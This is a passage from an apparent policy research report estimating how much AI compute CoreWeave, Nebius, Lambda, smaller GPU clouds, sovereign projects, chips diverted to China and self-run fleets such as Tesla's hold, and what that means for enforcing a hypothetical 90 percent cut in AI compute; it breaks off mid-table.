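An error of that size would change CoreWeave's share of world compute by about half a percentage point, which matters little for a 90 percent cut.

### Growth in 2026

CoreWeave has roughly doubled in size since then. It had 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of active power at the end of June, nearly 0.5 GW more than three months earlier, according to its second-quarter results (CoreWeave, 2026). It had about 3.7 GW under contract, including both active power and sites not yet in use. By the end of September, it had more than 1.7 GW active and more than 4.6 GW under contract, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, in the industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026).

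CoreWeave has not published the number of chips behind these figures, so the following table estimates its compute from its active power. The low estimate applies Abilene's 864 H100e per megawatt to the whole fleet. The high estimate starts from Epoch AI's 781,000 H100e and adds 1,090 H100e for each new megawatt, the rate Epoch AI's figures imply for chips installed in 2025.

| Date | Active power | Low estimate | High estimate |
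|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 0.85 GW | 0.73 million H100e | 0.78 million H100e |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | 1.3 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 1.5 million H100e | 1.7 million H100e |

The true figure could exceed the high estimate if CoreWeave has installed many of Nvidia's newest Vera Rubin systems, which should provide more compute per watt, but it had only begun to deploy them by the autumn.

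The total stock of Nvidia compute also roughly doubled over the same nine months, so CoreWeave's share of it has probably stayed at around 6 percent. That share could rise if the company uses all 4.6 GW of its contracted power, which at the same rates would support between 4 and 5 million H100e, close to what Google owned at the end of 2025. But nearly 2.9 GW of the contracted power was not yet running in September, and CoreWeave expected to finish the year with a little over 1.85 GW active. More than 1.3 GW of the contracted power is outside the US, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain, so shutting down the future fleet might require the help of several governments.

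Revenue has become a less reliable guide to the size of CoreWeave's fleet than it was in 2025. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, revenue rose by 42 percent while active power rose by about 13 percent. Revenue grew faster partly because chips installed in the spring had begun to earn money, and partly because CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25 percent in July and by another 10 percent later in the quarter. An estimate still based on rents of $2 and $3 an hour would therefore overstate the number of chips.

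### Who uses the chips

Microsoft provided 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to the prospectus for CoreWeave's share sale. Since then, the largest contracts CoreWeave has announced have been with OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI agreed to spend $11.9 billion and then another $4 billion, as CoreWeave reported in its results for the second quarter of 2025. Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue* reports contracts from later that year worth up to $6.5 billion with OpenAI and up to $14.2 billion with Meta. In its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), CoreWeave announced a further $21 billion from Meta and named Anthropic as a new customer, without giving the value of the Anthropic contract.

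These contracts with OpenAI and Meta are worth up to $57.6 billion in total. CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts but has not yet earned, was $99.4 billion at the end of March 2026. The company had earned about $7 billion since the start of 2025. Even if all of that came from OpenAI and Meta, they would account for about half of the backlog, provided their contracts run to full value. Microsoft and Anthropic would add to that share. The backlog is an imperfect measure of who uses the chips today, but new contracts last about five years on average, so the mix of customers should not change quickly.

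CoreWeave is also gaining other customers. In its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), it reported that the number of customers who had each brought in more than $100 million over twelve months had tripled in a year. By May 2026, ten customers had each committed at least $1 billion. Financial firms accounted for almost $10 billion of the backlog, including $6 billion that the trading firm Jane Street added in a single quarter, and robotics, autonomous driving and similar work for more than $1 billion. The machinery maker Caterpillar and the software company Bentley Systems signed up later.

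CoreWeave also tells investors that AI labs and AI start-ups without an investment-grade credit rating make up less than 30 percent of the backlog. This figure indicates how likely customers are to pay, but it is a poor measure of CoreWeave's independence from the largest AI companies, because Meta and Microsoft have excellent credit and their contracts are counted in the rest. Trading firms and robotics companies made up only about a tenth of the backlog in March. CoreWeave's customers are more diverse than in 2024, but hyperscalers and frontier labs still seem to account for most of its work.

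### Whether CoreWeave is a separate holder

If a government forbade OpenAI and Meta from using CoreWeave's machines, CoreWeave could probably rent them to other customers quickly. In May it had largely sold out its near-term capacity, and average prices were rising even for the A100, a chip two generations behind Blackwell. An order that applied only to users would change who used the compute without much reducing the amount used, so an order meant to reduce it would have to apply to CoreWeave itself.

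CoreWeave is a separate holder in this practical sense, but that is not enough reason for a cut to exempt it as a mid-tier company. Including it would add only one company to a short list. It had 51 active data centres at the end of June, according to Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), with an average of about 29 MW each. That is 25,000 to 30,000 H100e per site, far more than in a university server room. Including CoreWeave would therefore take modest extra work and extend the cut to another 4 percent of the world's AI compute.

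If a 90 percent cut in AI compute exempted CoreWeave, its chips would make up about two-fifths of the 10 percent that could keep running, and they would mostly serve companies whose own chips had been switched off.

A government could try to stop the CoreWeave chips that serve hyperscalers and frontier labs while letting customers such as Jane Street and Caterpillar keep using theirs. CoreWeave knows which customer has reserved which capacity, and it already sells some capacity on terms that let it interrupt the customer's work. If the backlog is a fair guide to who uses CoreWeave's chips, this rule would stop at least half of the fleet, and the chips still running would make up no more than about 2 percent of world compute.

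A partial shutdown would be hard to maintain, because inspectors would have to make sure that nobody rented the idle chips under another name and that the remaining customers did not resell their share. CoreWeave has also built private links to Google Cloud and software for running one job across several clouds, which would make it easier to move work to wherever the rules allowed it. A complete shutdown would be simpler to check, but it would stop Caterpillar's work as well as Meta's.

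CoreWeave leases nearly all its buildings, and expected to open its first self-built one in late 2026. No single landlord provides more than 17 percent of its active infrastructure, so shutting the fleet down through the landlords would take at least six of them and probably many more. CoreWeave has also begun to offer a service called Omni, in which it runs its cloud software on GPUs that customers own and keep in their own data centres. CoreWeave operates those chips but does not hold them, so an order that covered only what it owns would miss them.

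### What the debt means for a cut

CoreWeave pays for most of its chips with borrowed money. Its balance sheet showed about $21 billion of debt at the end of 2025 and $35 billion in June 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that the figure was $46.9 billion by the end of September.

CoreWeave does much of its long-term borrowing through delayed-draw term loans. A lender commits money for the equipment needed to fulfil a particular customer contract, and CoreWeave draws it as the data centres come into service. The customer's payments then repay the loan. CoreWeave arranged one such loan of $8.5 billion in early 2026 and another of $3.1 billion to finance its contracts with OpenAI and the AI company Cohere.

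Loans like these give lenders a claim on identifiable chips and contracts. The lenders presumably record what the equipment is, where it is and which customer pays for it. A government planning a cut would want much the same information.

Lenders' claims differ from loan to loan. The $8.5 billion loan is non-recourse, so if the contract fails, the lenders can take the assets behind the loan but cannot pursue the rest of CoreWeave. About $41.6 billion of the September total is recourse debt, which also gives lenders a claim on the company itself. Some lenders have no claim on particular chips, including those who provided more than $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026 through unsecured debt and bonds that convert into shares.

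Investors have become nervous about CoreWeave's borrowing. Some of its bonds recently yielded more than 16 percent, and its shares fell over 40 percent in the month before its November results, according to Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*. Interest cost $846 million in the third quarter, four times the company's operating income. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, has ruled out new unsecured borrowing by the parent company at current yields through 2027.

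CoreWeave has other sources of money. It expected to receive about $9 billion in advance payments and deposits from customers within three months of its November results. Nvidia, which supplies most of its chips, owns close to 13 percent of the company, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026). Nvidia also invested $2 billion of new capital in CoreWeave early in the year. In May, CoreWeave had no large debts due before 2029, apart from supplier credit and loans that it repays gradually from customers' payments. A default does not look imminent while the chips are running.

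If a cut stopped CoreWeave's service for a year or two, many customers could probably stop paying, because its backlog depends on delivering the service and keeping it available. The company expected interest of more than $1 billion in the last quarter of 2026, or over $4 billion a year at that rate. In June it had $7.5 billion of debt due within twelve months and only $6.9 billion in cash, part of which it could not freely spend. Without public money or a legal freeze on its debts, CoreWeave would probably default well before a two-year cut ended.

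In an ordinary default, lenders would have good reason to keep each cluster whole and find a new operator, because a running cluster with a paying customer is worth more than its GPUs would be if sold used. But a cut would leave no clusters running. If smaller companies were exempt, the chips would be worth most to buyers who could legally run them, and creditors might sell them in lots. The market for used chips looks strong enough for this, since CoreWeave's older GPUs rented for 30 to 50 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second.

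More than a million H100e held by one owner could then pass to dozens of new owners, many too small to appear on any list. Governments could prevent this by applying the order to the chips as well as the company, so that any buyer would have to keep them switched off until the cut ended.

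## Lambda, Nebius, Megaspeed and the smaller GPU clouds

CoreWeave publishes enough for outsiders to estimate its compute to within perhaps 15 percent. The other neoclouds are harder to measure. Nebius reports megawatts but not chips. Lambda seems to publish neither, so its revenue is the best guide. For many of the others, the main public evidence is a press release about a planned cluster. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, may have far fewer chips than it bought.

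The neoclouds in the residual may have owned at least 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or more than 8 percent of the world's AI compute. If so, adding CoreWeave's 4 percent brings the neoclouds' total share above the 10 percent that could keep running after a 90 percent cut.

### Nebius

Nebius is a Nasdaq-listed company based in Amsterdam. It was the parent of the Russian internet company Yandex until 2024, when it sold the Russian business and turned to renting out AI chips.

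Nebius ended 2025 with about 170 MW of active power, above a target of 100 MW, according to the investor news site Parameter. If this is IT power, and each megawatt supports about as much compute as it does at CoreWeave, Nebius owned roughly 150,000 H100e. That was less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute and less than a fifth of CoreWeave's.

It has grown quickly since then. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $980.8 million, nearly seven times the figure a year earlier, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год* (2026). Epoch AI's revenue check for CoreWeave gives a rough idea of the fleet behind that figure:

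- At $3 an hour per Blackwell GPU, with customers paying for 80 percent of the hours, Nebius would have needed about 185,000 GPUs.
- At $4 an hour, it would have needed about 140,000.

This comes to between 350,000 and 460,000 H100e, averaged over the quarter. The range is probably a little high, because some of the GPUs must be Hoppers, which provide less compute per dollar of rent.

Nebius spent $15.4 billion on buildings, equipment and intangible assets in the first nine months of 2026, which limits how much compute it could have bought. A rack of Blackwell GPUs with its networking typically costs a little under $50,000 per GPU, according to Epoch AI. If Nebius had spent everything on racks, it would have bought slightly more than 300,000 GPUs, or about 770,000 H100e. Much of the money must have gone to buildings and equipment not yet in use, so the lower estimate from revenue is plausible.

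Revenue will become a worse guide to compute as new contracts take effect. The deals Nebius signed in the third quarter are worth more than $25 million a year per megawatt. At 2,080 watts per B200, that is about $6 per GPU-hour, twice the rent Epoch AI assumed for 2025.

Nebius also publishes much larger power figures, with 4 GW contracted in the third quarter and a target of 5 GW by the end of the year. Contracted power means sites with commitments for land and electricity (The Energy Mag, 2026), not working computing capacity. If Nebius filled all 4 GW with chips at the computing capacity per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's Abilene site, it would have about 3.5 million H100e, around eight to ten times the estimate from its revenue.

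Connected power falls between the two measures and appears to mean electricity that has reached a data centre, whether or not chips are using it. Nebius expected to have 800 MW to 1 GW connected by the end of 2026. It had raised its target for contracted power in every quarterly report for a year but left its connected-power target unchanged, according to Rivkin's *Nebius Group (NASDAQ:NBIS)*. In November it announced that some capacity in other companies' buildings, including the later stages of a project in New Jersey, would not arrive until the first half of 2027.

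Most of Nebius's known business is with very large customers. S&P Global (2026) reports that by June 2026 it had more than $45 billion in long-term agreements, including commitments from Microsoft and a five-year contract with Meta worth up to $27 billion. Meta could account for about 60 percent of the total. As with CoreWeave, exempting Nebius from a cut would leave a hyperscaler with a large amount of rented compute.

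Contract totals are also easy to misread. Nebius reported that customers had signed more than $12 billion of contracts since the start of the third quarter, but its backlog of firm obligations grew by only $1.2 billion in that quarter, to $38.7 billion. Nebius earned about $1 billion over the same period, so only about $2 billion of new work can have entered the backlog by the end of September. Customers must have signed most of the remaining contracts later, or on terms that do not yet count as firm.

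Nebius has used both its own sites and leased ones. In its sustainability figures, it says its data centre in Mäntsälä, Finland, was the only site it owned that operated throughout 2025. It is now moving towards owning more of its sites. Nebius (2026) announced in its first-quarter results that it had secured land and up to 1.2 GW of power for an owned site in Pennsylvania. It is also developing another large campus in Missouri and plans a 240 MW data centre in Béthune, France.

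Nebius depends less on lenders than CoreWeave does. In June 2026 it had $8.5 billion of long-term debt and about $8 billion in cash, and it expected customers to pay $10 billion in advance during the year. Advance payments on qualifying third-quarter deals covered the full capital cost of fulfilling them, compared with 50–60 percent in the previous quarter. A long shutdown would hurt Nebius differently from CoreWeave, because many of the claims against it would come from customers who had already paid.

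### Lambda

Lambda, based in San Francisco, has been in business since 2012 and was still privately owned in August 2026. Alongside its cloud services, it sold AI workstations and servers until August 2025, when it closed the hardware business because GPUs had become too scarce and valuable to sell rather than rent out. The hardware business brought in about $100 million in 2024 and served 97 percent of the top US research universities, according to *No side quests for Lambda* (2026) by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The machines Lambda sold belong to their buyers, so they are not part of its fleet.

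Sacra estimates Lambda's annualised revenue at $760 million at the end of 2025. Nearly all of that should be from its cloud, since the hardware business had closed by then. On Epoch AI's assumptions about rents and use, the two extreme cases are:

| If the fleet were all | Rent per hour | GPUs needed | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $2 | 54,000 | 54,000 H100e |
| Blackwell | $3 | 36,000 | 90,000 H100e |

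Lambda therefore had perhaps 50,000 to 90,000 H100e, less than half a percent of the world's AI compute. Lambda does not publish full accounts, so this figure is based on another estimate and could easily be wrong by a third.

Lambda has probably grown a good deal since. In November 2025 it signed a multiyear, multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft for tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, according to BTW Media. Sacra's profile of Lambda describes an announced cluster of more than 10,000 GB300s, a Blackwell model. Some of these GPUs could be part of the Microsoft contract, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

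Lambda (2026) announced in August that it had closed a $926 million loan to buy and install GPUs for one customer with an investment-grade credit rating. At $50,000 per GPU, the loan would pay for about 18,500 Blackwells, or 46,000 H100e. This loan alone could therefore have added at least half as much compute as Lambda's fleet had at the end of 2025.

The loan uses a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to hold particular assets and the debt secured on them. An order addressed only to Lambda, Inc. might miss GPUs that such a vehicle owns, even though Lambda runs them. Governments would need to address the order to affiliated companies too, or to whoever operates the chips.

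### Counting the smaller clouds

Nobody publishes a full list of neoclouds, and Epoch AI says only that there are "at least dozens". The most precise count is in Structure Research's *Market Share Report*, which tracks 38 neocloud and sovereign operators and separately follows 14 individual companies. The true number of neoclouds is probably higher, since the report counts only the firms it tracks. The full report costs $9,500.

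If 38 operators shared 1.7 million H100e, they would average about 45,000 each, though their sizes are likely to be very uneven. Nebius, Lambda and Voltage Park together had roughly 250,000 H100e at the end of 2025. That total is consistent with CoreWeave's claim to be larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined, but it also means that most neocloud compute belongs to companies whose fleets are hard to estimate.

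Crusoe, one of the better-known companies in this group, developed the Abilene site for OpenAI, but Oracle owns the chips there. Counting those chips as Crusoe's would make Crusoe look larger than Nebius or Lambda.

Nscale, a London company, has agreed to supply Microsoft and Anthropic with far more compute than it has ever built. IREN began as a bitcoin miner and now buys AI chips for its data centres. Voltage Park is smaller, but its compute is easier to count because its 24,000 H100s are already in service.

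Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) collects public figures for clusters of Nvidia GPUs up to 1 July 2026. It separates chips that owners have deployed from those they are installing and those they have only announced. The following table combines its figures with the estimates for Nebius and Lambda. A dash means no figure is available, not that the company has no chips.

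| Owner or programme | Deployed | Installing | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 140,000–185,000 GPUs (estimate, third quarter of 2026) | – | 4 GW contracted, no GPU count |
| Lambda | 36,000–54,000 GPUs (estimate, end of 2025) | – | Tens of thousands of GPUs for Microsoft |
| Voltage Park | 24,000 H100s | – | – |
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | 10,000 Blackwells | – | – |
| SoftBank | 4,000 Blackwells | – | – |
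| Naver Cloud | 4,000 Blackwells | – | – |
| E2E Networks | 1,024 Blackwells | – | – |
| SK Telecom | About 1,000 Blackwells | – | – |
| IREN | – | – | 50,000 B300s |
| Nscale, for Microsoft | – | – | 200,000 GB300s |
| South Korea's national programme | – | – | 260,000 Blackwells |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | – | – | Up to 600,000 GB300s |

The largest programmes may be further along than the table shows. Air Street Press groups HUMAIN, South Korea and Nscale with other projects that are either announced or being installed, so some of their chips may already be on site.

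### How announcements inflate the estimates

The four largest announcements in the table add up to 1.11 million GPUs. At 2.5 H100e each, they would provide about 2.8 million H100e, while the whole mid-tier owned between 2.7 and 4 million at the end of 2025. Adding announced chips to working ones could therefore nearly double the mid-tier's apparent size.

Air Street Press finds the same pattern among Grace-Blackwell systems, which combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own processors. It counts 100,128 of these GPUs as deployed, 308,640 as being installed and 1.66 million as announced, so just under 5 percent of the total is in service. The number deployed passed 100,000 only around the time of the July count, when the first large GB300 clusters came online. These included a CoreWeave cluster with 8,192 GPUs and the AI company Mistral's cluster in France, with 13,800.

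That 5 percent overstates how far the industry is behind its promises, because companies publicize large projects but often don't announce when they install chips. Abilene had 510,000 H100e in March 2026, equal to about 200,000 Blackwells, which is twice the number of Grace-Blackwell GPUs that Air Street Press counts as deployed worldwide. Air Street Press may treat much of Abilene as still being installed, since the site's target is 450,000 GPUs.

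In total, Air Street Press has found about 460,000 deployed Hopper GPUs, 120,000 Blackwells of all kinds and 41,000 older A100s. Together they provide less than 0.8 million H100e. Nvidia had sold 13 or 14 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the index covers at most 6 percent of what exists. The index is useful for distinguishing the stages of named projects, but it would be far too low as an estimate of the world total.

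Announcements overstate capacity because the figure is often a maximum, as with HUMAIN's "up to" 600,000 chips, and because projects can take years and a company may announce the full amount before it has the money. For example, Nscale has contracts worth $103.4 billion with Microsoft and Anthropic (Rijo 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*), but its $44.6 billion project for Anthropic still lacked committed financing in November. Nscale had lost more than a billion dollars in half a year. It had filed to go public in September (Deutscher 2026, *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*) but had not yet set a price for its shares.

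If that financing does not arrive, Nscale could lose more than two-fifths of its contract value. The total number of chips need not fall, because chips are scarce and another buyer would probably take them. Governments preparing for a cut would do better to count chips when they are delivered, and to use announcements as a rough guide to where new clusters might appear.

### How the same chip is counted twice

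Resale between clouds causes another error. Suppose a neocloud buys 10,000 GPUs and rents them to Microsoft, which rents them on to a start-up. Each company could truthfully claim to have 10,000 GPUs, and adding their claims would give 30,000.

This happens on a large scale because Microsoft has signed contracts with Nebius, Nscale and Lambda as well as CoreWeave. Nscale's 200,000 GB300s could appear in one estimate as Nscale's and in another as part of Microsoft's cloud. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to rent back some of its own chips from Lambda, according to the news list in AccessIPOs' *Lambda IPO*. Those chips were part of Lambda's fleet but could also appear in a description of Nvidia's research computing.

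Power figures can also be counted twice. A neocloud that rents space counts the megawatts in its capacity, and the landlord may count them too. AI labs also announce contracts in gigawatts. Air Street Press counts 26 GW for OpenAI and 6 GW for Anthropic, most of it not yet built. Clouds will supply some of that power, so adding the labs' figures to the contracted power of CoreWeave, Nebius and others would count some sites twice.

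There are simple ways to avoid counting the same chips twice. Epoch AI assigns each chip to the cloud company that owns it, regardless of who rents it. Air Street Press counts a cluster once, under its owner or operator, and leaves out the tenants. Structure Research requires the capacity that companies own to equal the capacity that customers use, so every chip in its data has one owner and one final user. Its approach is the most informative because it records both owners and users but keeps them separate.

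Double counting could also make a cut look deeper than it was. A planner might include Nscale's chips in Microsoft's total and assume that an order to Microsoft would stop them. Microsoft could comply by no longer using the chips, and Nscale could then rent them to somebody else. The planner would record a reduction of half a million H100e even though all the chips were still running.

### Sovereign AI projects

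Sovereign AI projects accounted for 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, or roughly $29 billion. If they also received 15 percent of its chips, they gained about 1.4 million H100e that year.

Most of these sovereign projects belong to companies, often neoclouds, and the two groups' holdings probably overlap heavily. The residual was about 3.4 million H100e. If neoclouds held at least 1.7 million and sovereign projects held a separate 1.4 million, at most about 300,000 would remain. Even the lowest estimate of chips diverted to China would account for all of these, leaving none for companies' own clusters, universities or laboratories. Therefore, either many sovereign chips must also be neocloud chips, or the neoclouds' share must be smaller than Epoch AI supposes.

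Nvidia's list of countries also supports this. It has said that customers based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK account for most of its sovereign sales. Nebius is based in the Netherlands, Nscale in the UK and Megaspeed in Singapore. Nvidia does not name the customers, but if Nebius is one of them, some "sovereign" chips may be in the US, where Nebius is building its largest sites. Based on the list, Epoch AI also thinks that sovereign projects overlap very little with the hyperscalers' own data centres abroad.

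HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, is closer to the usual meaning of "sovereign" because the country's sovereign wealth fund owns it. The state therefore controls HUMAIN, even though a company would hold the chips. Its planned 600,000 GB300s would provide about 1.5 million H100e, slightly more than all of Nvidia's sovereign customers seem to have bought in 2025. Nvidia does not list Saudi Arabia among the leading countries for sovereign customers, which suggests that HUMAIN had received few of the chips by then.

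Deutsche Telekom's Munich cluster is far smaller but already exists. The telecoms company, in which the German state has a minority stake, runs it as a cloud for industry. It has 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, or about 25,000 H100e, which makes it roughly the size of an average CoreWeave site. The next largest clusters of its type in the Air Street Press data belong to SoftBank in Japan and Naver Cloud in South Korea, with 4,000 GPUs each. Naver's chips could also be part of South Korea's national programme, so a list that includes both the company and the programme might count them twice.

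A shutdown would depend more on whether a project's government would enforce the order than on whether the project is called sovereign. Germany could order Deutsche Telekom to switch off its cluster much as it could order any other company. Saudi Arabia would have to shut down a company it owns and regards as a national project, so it would have an obvious reason to ask for an exemption. That exemption would cover 1.5 million H100e, equal to three-quarters of the compute that a 90 percent cut could have left running at the end of 2025.

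### Megaspeed

The estimates so far assume that a company still has the chips it bought, which may not be true of Megaspeed. Epoch AI reports an allegation that Megaspeed's data centres contained tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had ordered from Nvidia, and that the missing chips may have gone to China.

US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In June 2025, an in-person check took place at the company in Singapore, with help from local law enforcement. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, according to US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). By November 2026, the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into possible breaches of export controls.

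The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist later that month, as The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country would continue its own investigation.

Megaspeed says that it cooperated with the US inspections and takes export laws seriously. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). In a statement quoted in The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026), it welcomed "appropriate scrutiny" and promised to show that it operates responsibly.

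Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia complied with export controls. A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). But Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as PBS News reports in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

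The allegation is unproven, and a gap between orders and installed chips can have innocent causes. Some chips may have been in storage, in transit to a data centre, or at a site that the count left out, and Nvidia may never have delivered part of an order. Such delays could explain a shortfall in June 2025, but would not easily explain one that persisted into late 2026, more than a year after Nvidia's last sale. The law firm's census could resolve the question if it matches individual chips to Nvidia's sales records, although Megaspeed is paying for it and investigators will presumably want to check the result.

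The allegation against Megaspeed concerns where the chips went, so having Chinese customers on its machines would not prove it either. As of early 2026, US export controls allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a customer of Oracle's AI cloud.

Even a large shortfall would be a small share of the world stock. Fifty thousand missing GPUs would provide 50,000 H100e if they were all Hoppers and about 125,000 if they were all Blackwells, or at most 0.6 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. The case matters more as a test of whether records can account for chips, because two years after the investigation began, the authorities had still not publicly accounted for one neocloud's chips, even with help from Singapore and access to the company.

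### Chips diverted to mainland China

Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of compute was diverted to mainland China in 2024 and 2025. The wide range is reasonable because both buyers and sellers have a strong reason to hide the trade.

The evidence includes an earlier estimate by Grunewald and Fist (2025) that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s were shipped to China in 2024. Epoch AI cites reports of more than $1 billion in black-market sales in a single quarter of 2025. It also cites the Megaspeed allegation and a 2026 US indictment concerning Nvidia servers worth at least $500 million and possibly $2.5 billion.

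A rough conversion of this evidence assumes that every chip in the 2024 study was an H100 and that all the money in the later cases bought Blackwells at $50,000 each.

| Evidence | Generous conversion |
|---|---|
| Earlier study of 2024 | 100,000 H100e |
| Black-market sales in one quarter of 2025 | 50,000 H100e |
| Servers in the 2026 indictment | 125,000 H100e |
| Megaspeed, if 50,000 Blackwells were missing | 125,000 H100e |
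| **Total** | **400,000 H100e** |

The total is only slightly above the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and some of the cases may overlap. For the true figure to be near 1.6 million, there would have to be much more diversion than these examples show. That is possible, since the examples cover only part of the two years and the 2024 study is very uncertain, but the lower half of the range has more direct support.

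Epoch AI's central estimate is that Chinese customers have legally bought about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia compute since 2022. Chips diverted in just two years could amount to between three-quarters of and four times that amount. Epoch AI considers it plausible that Chinese customers obtained more Nvidia compute illegally than legally in 2024 and 2025.

The official figure is low partly because H100e compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under the export rules, has about 15 percent of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so 100,000 H20s count as about 15,000 H100e. However, the H20 has plenty of fast memory and runs trained models better than this conversion suggests. Official sales may rise because the US has licensed exports of the more powerful H200 to China, although Nvidia had not begun shipping it there by January 2026.

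Including diverted chips would raise China's share of the world's AI compute from about 5 percent to between 6.5 and 13 percent, and lower the mid-tier's share by the same amount.

Diverted chips are a particular problem for any cut that relies on a list of owners, because the buyer in the sales records no longer has them. They made up 1.5 to 8 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If governments could not find them or persuade Beijing to shut them down, they would take up 15 to 80 percent of the compute that a 90 percent cut could leave running, before any exemptions.

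## Companies that run their own clusters

Some companies buy AI chips and run them for their own work instead of renting them from a cloud. Tesla uses its chips to train driving software, drug makers use theirs to search for new molecules, and trading firms use theirs to forecast prices. These on-premises fleets probably held between 0.2 and 1.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 1 to 6.5 percent of the world's AI compute. The range is wide because few owners publish anything about their chips.

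### Tesla

Tesla is the clearest exception. In an investor presentation cited by Epoch AI, the company reported AI training capacity of 120,000 H100e at the end of September 2025. That was about 0.6 percent of the world's AI compute, somewhat less than Nebius owned at the end of 2025 and more than Lambda did.

The public index by Air Street Press gives Tesla only about 66,000 H100e, because it counts a single cluster in Texas called Cortex. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), the filing that contains the presentation, puts Cortex at 81,000. The gap of 54,000 between the two totals therefore has two parts:

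- About 15,000 H100e were at Cortex but are missing from the index. Air Street Press lists Cortex among its Hopper clusters, so it may have left out newer Blackwell chips, or its figure may simply be old.
- About 39,000 H100e were outside Cortex. Tesla does not say where they were or whether it owned them all, so some could have been rented.

Tesla's own fleet was between 81,000 and 120,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Tesla does not explain how it converts its chips into H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI accepts the conversion as stated. Epoch AI thinks most or all of the chips are made by Nvidia.

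The fleet has grown quickly since then. The table below shows what Tesla has published about its Texas clusters. The later rows come from Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) and *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

| Published | Cortex 1 | Cortex 2 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 81,000 H100e | – |
| April 2026 | More than 100,000 H100e | More than 130,000 H100e, including expected capacity |
| July 2026 | More than 90 MW | More than 115 MW |

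Cortex 2 had started training work by April, but Tesla's figure for it included chips that were not yet running. In July Tesla changed Cortex 2's status from "early ramp" to "production" and reported capacity in megawatts instead of H100e, which makes the two updates hard to compare. At the 864 H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's Abilene site, 205 MW would power about 177,000 H100e. Tesla's April figures imply about 230,000. The Texas clusters probably had between 177,000 and 230,000 H100e by mid-2026, and Tesla planned to keep expanding Cortex 2 for the rest of the year.

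Tesla may measure power more narrowly than CoreWeave does. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per GPU, 66,000 Hoppers would need about 97 MW, yet Tesla rates a cluster of more than 100,000 H100e at "more than 90 MW". The cluster's actual power could also be well above 90 MW, which would explain part of the difference.

These figures exclude the chips in Tesla's cars. Tesla trains its driving software in data centres, but the finished software runs on a computer in each car, which uses chips Tesla designed for the purpose. Tesla had delivered 9.7 million cars by June 2026. If each car's computer had a twentieth of an H100's capacity, the cars together would have had 485,000 H100e, several times as much as the training fleet in 2025.

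That total would mean little because the cars could not pool their capacity. Training a large model requires chips that exchange data constantly over a fast network, and a parked car has at best a home internet connection. Car chips therefore do not count as AI compute, and Buterin's cut would not apply to them. Switching them off would disable driving features for millions of people and barely slow AI development.

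Tesla is a mid-tier holder by definition, but it has ties to a frontier lab. Elon Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Tesla's cars come with xAI's assistant, Grok, and the two companies are planning a chip factory together. A cut that shut down xAI but exempted Tesla would leave Musk with roughly 200,000 H100e.

### Fleets in other industries

The drug industry's best-known clusters are much smaller. Eli Lilly announced its cluster, LillyPod, in *Lilly partners with NVIDIA to build the industry's most powerful AI supercomputer* (2025). According to Nvidia, Lilly owns and runs the cluster, which has 1,016 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. At 2.5 H100e per GPU, it provides about 2,500 H100e. Buntz (2026) reports in *Eli Lilly's LillyPod supercomputer goes live with 1,016 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that it went into service at Lilly's Indianapolis campus in late February 2026.

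Before LillyPod, the biotechnology company Recursion described its BioHive-2 cluster as the largest that any drug company owned and ran. BioHive-2 has 504 H100s, according to R&D World, and in June 2025 it ranked 69th on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. A hundred drug companies with clusters of that size would together own about 50,000 H100e, less than half of what Tesla reported.

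Trading firms can own far more. XTX Markets, which trades about $250 billion a day using machine-learning forecasts, has more than 25,000 GPUs in its research cluster and only 300 employees. It does not say what kind they are, as Data Center Dynamics notes in *Financial trading firm XTX to open data center in Finland*, and the answer makes a large difference:

| If all 25,000 GPUs were | Compute |
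|---|---|
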